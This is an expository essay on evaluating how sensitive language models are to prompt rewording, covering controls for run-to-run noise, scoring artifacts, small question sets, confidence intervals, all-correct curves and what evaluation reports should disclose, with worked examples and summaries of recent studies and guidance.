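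*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* measured how misleading a single run per prompt can be. Twelve models listed uses for a plastic bottle in response to ten prompts, 100 times each. The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in originality and in the number of ideas came from each source.

| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
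|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Prompts that suit some models better than others | 12.07% | about 10.8% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |

An evaluator who tests one model with one run per prompt can't separate the variation in the last three rows. Differences between repeated runs make up 18% of that combined variation for originality and 69% for the number of ideas, so most of the apparent effect of the prompt on the number of ideas would be noise. Averaging ten runs per prompt would reduce the noise in the number of ideas to about 18%. The 36% for originality overstates the effect of rewording, because five of the ten prompts used different strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona.

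### Repeating the original wording

To control for random variation, an evaluator can ask the original question as many times as there are wordings in the test. Suppose an evaluator asks 200 questions in six wordings each, the original and five rewordings, and 60 questions (30%) draw more than one answer. The evaluator then asks each original question six times, and 44 questions (22%) draw more than one answer, so rewording adds only about eight percentage points. Both tests need the same number of answers per question, because the share of questions with more than one answer rises as more answers are collected. Comparing six wordings with two repeats would make rewording look worse than it is.

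The eight-point difference is also uncertain. If answers to 30 questions differed only across wordings and answers to 14 differed only across repeats, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 14 points.

Repeating only the original wording can mislead if that wording is unusually stable or unstable. Suppose a model says Yes 95% of the time to half of a question's wordings and 75% of the time to the other half. If it is asked six randomly chosen wordings once each, it will give more than one answer 62% of the time. If it is asked the original six times, it will do so 26% of the time when the original is in the 95% half and 82% of the time when it is in the 75% half. Rewording would seem to cause most of the instability in the first case and to reduce it in the second.

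It's better to run every wording at least twice and compare pairs. In this example, two answers to different wordings disagree 25.5% of the time, and two answers to the same wording disagree 23.5% of the time on average, so the wording adds two points. *JudgeSense* uses this design, with two templates and two runs of each. Some of its results for rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 were:

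| Judge | Same rating after rewording | Same rating when repeated | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 64.4% | 97.4% | 33.0 points |
| Claude Haiku | 79.2% | 99.8% | 20.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84.0% | 90.2% | 6.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (one of two setups) | 62.8% | 63.0% | 0.2 points |

Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V4 Flash look equally sensitive to wording without the control, but the control shows that DeepSeek's answers disagree almost as much when the prompt isn't reworded.

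That doesn't show that wording has no effect on DeepSeek, because noise can hide an effect. Suppose a judge with no randomness switches from Yes to No on a fifth of the items when the template changes. Its agreement across templates falls by 20 points. If a noisy judge's chance of saying Yes instead drops from 60% to 40% on every item, it also says Yes 20 points less often, but its agreement falls by only 4 points. *JudgeSense* therefore doesn't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time. When Claude Haiku was run through an agent program instead of being called directly, its agreement with itself on coherence fell to 68.4%, and the measured loss of agreement from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4.

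Repeated runs of one wording measure only noise. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that no number of these runs can show how a model behaves on other wordings, since two models can respond identically to that wording and differently to all the others. Repeated runs of the original wording also don't detect faulty rewordings, because the original doesn't contain the fault that changes the answer.

Rewording can serve as the control when an evaluator studies something else. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the 14.9% is not good evidence of bias. The 14.1% should in turn be compared with how often answers change when the same prompt is run repeatedly, a control they added for another medical dataset.

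### Does rigid scoring create the instability?

If a scoring program accepts only "B", it marks a model wrong for writing "the second option", even when that answer is right. When one template leads the model to write letters and another leads it to write sentences, these errors make accuracy seem to depend on the wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work came from such scoring errors.

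The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 shared templates, without random sampling, and scored most of the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, regardless of what the model would have written. In the other method, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the model's answer and decided whether it meant the same as the correct one.

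On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Scoring with the judge model cut the standard deviation to 0.5 points and raised the average rank correlation between templates, for the same four open models, from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the rules already matched equivalent expressions such as 1/2 and 0.5, the two methods gave nearly the same correlation. So rules can work well if they accept every correct form of an answer.

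The improvement in rankings was less complete elsewhere. For the four open models on GPQA-Diamond, the correlation rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. The paper's main figure of 0.90 also includes three stronger commercial models, and models are easier to rank when their scores are further apart.

These results are good evidence that rigid scoring exaggerates changes in average accuracy, but they don't show that models answer individual questions consistently. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time, ranging from 52% on GPQA-Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA. They interpret this as minimal variation. I would interpret it as the verdict changing at least once on 27% of questions, even with the scoring problem largely removed. Some of those changes may be random, since they report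 no repeated runs.

Later studies also find instability without rigid scoring. Faghih and colleagues used free-form answers, graded the factual ones by agreement among four judge models, and found many questions on which correctness changed with the wording. *JudgeSense* asks for one of a few fixed labels and counts unreadable replies separately, so strict matching can't explain much of its result. Beyond random variation, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. The last two are weaker evidence because they don't reliably exceed the researchers' two-point threshold when related models aren't counted as independent.

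The five-point scale inflated the coherence result. When the researchers reduced the five ratings to high and low, the effect fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. On the five-point scale, a one-point change counts as a full disagreement, though for many purposes it hardly matters.

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, applied the repeated-wording control to free-form answers. They asked OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search to recommend products, and measured the overlap between two answers as the number of brands in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.50 to 0.61 when the same wording was repeated, and 0.288 between rewordings they considered cosmetic. A brand counted as recommended only if two judge models agreed that it was. The judges often disagreed, but random grading errors affect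 repeats and rewordings alike, so comparing the two largely accounts for them.

The difference is probably real, but I doubt all of it is inconsistency. The cosmetic rewordings include "what are the best CRMs?" and "recommend a CRM" (a CRM is a program for managing customers). The first asks for several products and the second for one. If one answer lists five brands and the other names only the first, their overlap is 0.2, although the answers agree. The repeats also came from a separate set of 50 prompts. The researchers work for Unusual, a company with a commercial interest in how AI systems recommend brands.

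A judge model can also make mistakes, and as with faulty rewordings, the chance that a question is affected grows with the number of answers. If the judge misgrades 1% of a consistent model's answers at random, about 10% of questions with ten answers each will have at least one grading error. Regrading the answers that differ from the rest would catch most of these errors.

### Too few questions

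When an evaluator compares prompts on a small set of questions, the top-scoring prompt may just suit those questions. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, using 20 prompts, three small open models, and questions from GSM8K and MMLU. They drew five random sets of questions, ranked the prompts on each set, and counted how many times the most frequent winner came first.

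With 200 questions per set, it came first in one to three of the five sets, depending on the model and benchmark. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, a different prompt came first in each set. The full rankings were more stable, with average correlations from 0.60 to 0.91, because the bad prompts stayed near the bottom while the good ones changed order. Five sets are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the pattern appears for all three models.

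Chance alone can produce large score differences between templates. Suppose 20 templates are equally good, and any two of them differ in correctness on a fifth of the questions. With 200 questions, the difference between two templates has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the best of the 20 will typically score about eight points above the worst. An evaluator would need about 3,500 questions to reduce that gap to two points.

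Scoring may have added to the instability in this study. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 23% to 35% on GSM8K with the prompts that Du and colleagues selected for it, whereas Faghih and colleagues measured 91% on the same benchmark. Such a large gap suggests that many responses were cut off, left out the reasoning or failed to match the expected format. The 20 prompts also differed in their reasoning cues and output constraints, so the ranking may partly reflect which prompts produced answers that the scoring program could read.

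## What should a report say about wordings that were not tested?

Suppose an evaluator asks a travel insurer's chatbot 300 questions, with 12 rewordings of each. The chatbot answers 240 correctly every time, fails once on 30, twice on 18 and six times on 12. The evaluator could correctly report either an average accuracy of 96.2% or an all-correct rate of 80.0%. But a reader who sees only one of these figures, and doesn't know where the rewordings came from, can't judge how the chatbot will do with the next customer.

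### What a reader needs to know

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The target population of wordings | A claim about customers' messages needs different evidence from a claim about a generator's output. |
| The paraphrase generator, its version, instructions and temperature, and whether it wrote the rewordings singly or in batches | These settings determine which wordings could appear in the test and whether they were independent draws. |
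| The number of rewordings per question, before and after filtering | Some scores change with the number tested, and a filter that rejects many rewordings may remove the unusual ones. |
| The validity rate, who checked it and how many rewordings they read | Faulty rewordings can make a consistent model look unstable. |
| The number of runs of each wording, and the tested model's temperature | Answers can change between runs even when the wording doesn't. |
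| Whether the evaluator sampled the wordings or searched for failures | A sample can estimate a failure rate, but a search can only show that failures exist. |

The report should give the number of rewordings for each question, or at least the range, and not just the average, because questions with fewer rewordings have fewer chances to fail.

The validity rate is itself an estimate. If a checker reads 100 rewordings and finds two faulty ones, the upper limit on the share of faulty rewordings is 6.2% with 95% confidence. Readers need the count, "98 of 100", to calculate this limit, because "98% valid" leaves out the sample size.

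A search can also make a model look better. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, describes how evaluators can adjust a prompt to bring out a model's full ability, and tells them to do this on different questions from those used for the final score. The score then fairly measures what the model can do with a well-chosen prompt, but users who haven't tuned their prompts may get worse answers. A reader therefore needs to know how many prompts the evaluator tried and how they chose the final one.

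### Intervals and bounds

A report that gives an average should also give an interval that includes the variation between wordings. In the chatbot example, each question has its own rewordings, so the evaluator can average the 12 results for each question and calculate the standard error from the 300 averages. This gives an interval of 95.0% to 97.3% for similar questions reworded by the same generator.

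With shared templates, the evaluator has to calculate the interval from the differences between template scores. Suppose a model scores 78, 81, 80, 84 and 77 on five templates. The mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 2.7, so the standard error is 2.7/√5, or 1.2 points. With only five templates, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, and the interval runs from 76.6 to 83.4. This interval applies only to the questions in the benchmark. To cover similar questions as well, the evaluator has to add the question term from the variance formula.

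Intervals that leave out variation from the prompt and the judge can be badly wrong. On a task in which models rated political ideology, Messing found that the usual intervals contained the true value 49% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included both sources and their interactions. On this task, the choice of judge model probably mattered more than the wording. Messing also warns that with as few as three prompts or judges, even the fuller intervals contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time, unless the evaluator uses simulation to correct for the small number.

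If the chatbot answers every tested rewording correctly, the report should give a lower bound on the pass rate and name the generator of the rewordings. By the zero-failure formula, 12 correct answers out of 12 support a pass rate of at least 78% on that question. The evaluator could write: "With 95% confidence, the chatbot correctly answers at least 78% of the rewordings that Model G produces for this question." Without "that Model G produces", the sentence would become a claim about customers' wordings, which the test doesn't support. The bound also requires that the evaluator chose the question before seeing the results.

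### Scores that depend on the number of wordings

For an all-correct, any-disagreement or worst-of-n score, the evaluator should report a curve showing the score for each number of wordings. This doesn't require any more model calls. If a question has m tested wordings and the model fails on f of them, a random n of the m all pass with probability

C(m − f, n) / C(m, n)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 12 wordings, one failure and n = 5, this is 462/792, or 58%. A random five leave out seven of the 12 wordings, so the one failure has a 7 in 12 chance of being left out.

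Averaging this probability over all 300 questions gives the all-correct rate that a smaller test would have found on average:

| Wordings per question | All-correct rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% |
| 2 | 93.3% |
| 5 | 87.8% |
| 8 | 83.9% |
| 10 | 81.8% |
| 12 | 80.0% |

The rate is still falling by almost a percentage point with each added wording, so 80% is not a lower limit. The evaluator can estimate an interval for any point on the curve by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's 12 results together. At n = 5, the interval is about three percentage points either way.

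The same calculation lets readers compare studies that used different numbers of rewordings. Suppose another study tests a rival chatbot on the same 300 questions, with five rewordings each, and reports an all-correct rate of 84%. The first chatbot's 80% looks four points worse, but with five rewordings it would have scored 87.8%, nearly four points better. Even that lead could be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about five points.

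For the any-disagreement rate, the evaluator applies the formula to each answer in turn. If seven of 12 wordings draw answer A and five draw answer B, five wordings chosen at random all draw A with probability 21/792 and all draw B with probability 1/792, so they disagree about 97% of the time. For graded worst-of-n scores, the evaluator instead uses the weights described with the results of Cao and colleagues.

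The formula can only convert the results of a larger test into those of a smaller one. A question that passes five wordings might fail on the sixth, and predicting how often that happens requires an assumption about how failure rates vary between questions. When filtering leaves questions with different numbers of rewordings, n can't be larger than the smallest of those numbers unless the evaluator drops some questions. The dropped questions are likely to be the ones that are hard to reword, so the report should state how many were dropped.

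Even when two studies are compared at the same number of rewordings, their scores measure different things if one sampled its rewordings and the other searched for ones that cause failures.

### Comparing two models

It is better to give both models the same wordings and subtract their scores on each one. Suppose a second model scores 76, 78, 79, 81 and 75 on the five templates above. It averages 77.8, with an interval of 74.8 to 80.8, which overlaps heavily with the first model's 76.6 to 83.4. But the first model scores higher on every template, by 2, 3, 1, 3 and 2 points. The average difference is 2.2 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.2. If the evaluator had used different templates for each model, the same scores would have given an interval of about −1.5 to 5.9 for the difference, so the comparison would have been inconclusive.

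When each question has its own rewordings, the evaluator can average each model's results on each question, take the difference between the two models, and calculate the interval from those differences. In *SafeLLM4SE*, a guide to evaluating models that write software, Ortin (2026) recommends resampling each question's pair of results as a unit, which keeps the two results linked.

Testing two models on the same wordings isn't a fair comparison if the wordings favor one of them. Wordings that an evaluator collected because model A failed on them will make model A look worse than model B. If model A wrote the rewordings itself, it may have an advantage, as Qwen3-8B seemed to in *Hallucination-R1*.

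### The gap that no interval covers

None of these intervals accounts for the difference between the generator's wordings and the ones users type. Unless the evaluator has tested a sample of real messages, the report can only describe this difference in words.

Messing compares gaps in a benchmark's coverage of its subject to what survey researchers call coverage error. For example, a toxicity test that leaves out coded hate speech can give a precise result, but that result doesn't cover coded hate speech. Messing is similarly cautious about wording and treats its measured effect as a lower bound, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the study's prompt variants and they may be more alike than variants written by people would be.

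The report should describe the untested wordings specifically enough for a reader to act on the description. If it says "Model G wrote complete sentences with no misspellings, and many of our customers type a few keywords", the insurer knows which messages to collect and test next. "Results may not generalize" is too vague to help, because it applies to any evaluation. If the evaluator can tell which direction the error is likely to go, the report should also state the direction and the reason.

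### What existing guidance asks for

Current benchmarks report little of this. Messing surveyed ten widely used ones, including MMLU, Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing software bugs. None of them separates the variation due to the prompt from other sources, and five give no error bars. This matters less for Chatbot Arena because its users write their own prompts, so its error bars already include the variation between wordings, though nobody can tell how much of the total it makes up.

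*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, mainly asks evaluators to state which of the two they are estimating and what they assume, because the second has a wider interval. Its method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on a test of spotting invalid arguments, but their results on individual questions were less consistent on the invalid-argument test.

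The summary draws this distinction for the choice of questions, but it also applies to the choice of wordings. An evaluator should state whether an accuracy estimate covers only the 12 wordings tested or all the wordings that the generator might produce. If the evaluator treats rewordings as repeated trials in such an analysis, the inconsistency within a question will combine the effect of wording with random variation between runs.

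*SafeLLM4SE*, from September 2026, replaces a fixed number of runs with a target precision. The evaluator starts with a minimum number of runs, calculates an interval after each further run, and stops when the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. Ortin tested two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with a minimum of 30 runs and a target width of one percentage point. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached the target after 30 runs, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which was less stable, reached it after 67.

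All of those runs used the same prompts. Ortin asks evaluators to report the exact prompts, the number of runs and the stopping rule, but does not ask them to test other wordings. Gemini's interval of 92.9% to 93.8% therefore applies only to the original wording of those 164 problems.

An evaluator could use the same procedure for rewordings by drawing a new wording at each step instead of repeating the old one. For right-or-wrong answers, Ortin uses the Wilson interval, which doesn't shrink to zero width when every answer is correct. With a target width of ten percentage points, a question with no failures would need 35 wordings, and one that fails half the time would need 381. Most of the wordings would therefore go to the unstable questions. The report would then have to give the number of wordings for each question, and compare all-correct rates only at the same number of wordings.

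Kishore's November 2026 tutorial deals with wording most directly. In its checklist, Kishore asks researchers to report every prompt wording and how they established that the wordings were equivalent. Kishore recommends having two experts confirm this before collecting any data, and warns that near-identical paraphrases hide error while paraphrases that change the grading criteria inflate it. The checklist also includes the size of each source of variation, with an interval. It omits who or what wrote the wordings, how many the researcher rejected, and whether anyone searched for bad ones. These omissions matter more for thousands of generated questions than for a few handwritten grading prompts.

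Government guidance on wording is less specific. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft of another guide, AI 800-2. The draft warns that changing a prompt's format can shift the results and that a statistical analysis may not account for this. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that this doesn't go far enough, and that evaluators should vary the wording systematically and report how performance changes. It doesn't propose a number of rewordings, although the researchers use five runs per task in their own tests.

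The July 2026 NAAIMES guide asks evaluators to run several trials of each question, record their prompt templates and report uncertainty. It also advises choosing a statistic that fits the purpose, such as a worst-case score for assessing risk. Evaluators who reword a prompt to improve it should record how each change affected the results. But the guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it doesn't ask evaluators to test the finished prompt against equivalent wordings, so an evaluator could follow it completely and still publish a worst-case score from a single wording.

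### "Robust to paraphrasing"

An evaluator with the chatbot results might be tempted to write: "Our chatbot is robust to paraphrasing." The sentence doesn't identify whose paraphrases it is about or what "robust" means. One reader could take it as a claim about the 96.2% average, and another as a promise that rewording never causes an error, which is false for a fifth of the questions. A report on the same invented test could instead read:

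> We want to know how well the chatbot answers questions that customers type in English. We tested 300 questions with 12 rewordings each. Model G (version 3.1, temperature 1, instructions in the appendix) wrote rewordings one at a time until 12 for each question had passed an automatic check of meaning. The check rejected 580 of the 4,180 rewordings. We did not select rewordings by whether the chatbot failed on them. Two people read a random 100 of the 3,600 that passed and judged two faulty. The chatbot's average accuracy was 96.2%, with a 95% interval of 95.0% to 97.3% for similar questions reworded by Model G. It answered 80.0% of the questions correctly under all 12 rewordings, which corresponds to 87.8% under five. The rate was still falling at 12, so more rewordings would probably lower it further. We ran every rewording twice and used the first run for these scores. Two answers to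 a question differed in correctness 5.7% of the time when the wording differed and 2.1% of the time when it was the same. The two readers also checked the 138 rewordings that the chatbot answered wrongly, mixed with 138 that it answered correctly, without knowing which were which. They judged nine of the wrongly answered ones faulty. Counting those nine as correct would raise the average to 96.4% and the all-correct rate to at most 83%. We did not test any customer messages, which are often shorter than Model G's rewordings and contain more misspellings, so the chatbot's accuracy with customers may be below 95.0%, the bottom of the interval.

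Some evaluators will object that this is too much work, and past experience supports them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and score lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature. The paper notes that evaluators have not widely adopted earlier documentation forms, which take a lot of effort and often duplicate other records. Its own format therefore makes every field optional, on the grounds that a partly completed record is still useful.

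Most of the model report takes little extra work. The evaluator already knows which generator wrote the rewordings, how many the filter rejected and how many times each one was run, and can draw the curve from results already collected. The main expenses are the human checks and the extra model calls, and the price of those calls depends on the task. Messing made 50,760 calls to judge models for about $12, but a test in which an agent works for hours on each task may allow for only one or two wordings.

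A small pilot can show whether more wordings are worth testing. Messing suggests using 30 questions, three wordings and five runs, for a total of 450 calls. I would use more wordings and fewer runs, because with only three wordings the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the estimate. Seven wordings with two runs each would take 420 calls and narrow that range, at best, to between 0.6 and 2.2 times the estimate.

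It may also be reasonable to skip extra wordings where they are unlikely to matter. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a test of gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt usually has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple benchmarks, but can have a large one in tests of agents. The claim about simple benchmarks is plausible, but with only 198 questions, the test could easily have missed an effect of two or three points.

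At a minimum, a report should give the generator, the number of rewordings, the score at that number and the population that the evaluator didn't test. For the chatbot, this takes three sentences:

> Model G reworded each of 300 questions until 12 versions had passed an automatic check of meaning. The chatbot's average accuracy was 96.2%, and it answered 80.0% of the questions correctly in all 12 versions. We did not test customers' own messages.

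The evaluator should also publish the number of failures on each question, so that other researchers can calculate the all-correct rate for any smaller n. The evaluator can publish these counts even when the questions have to stay private to keep them out of models' training data. An evaluator who could test only one wording can still write: "We tested one wording of each question, so we don't know how much rewording would change these results."
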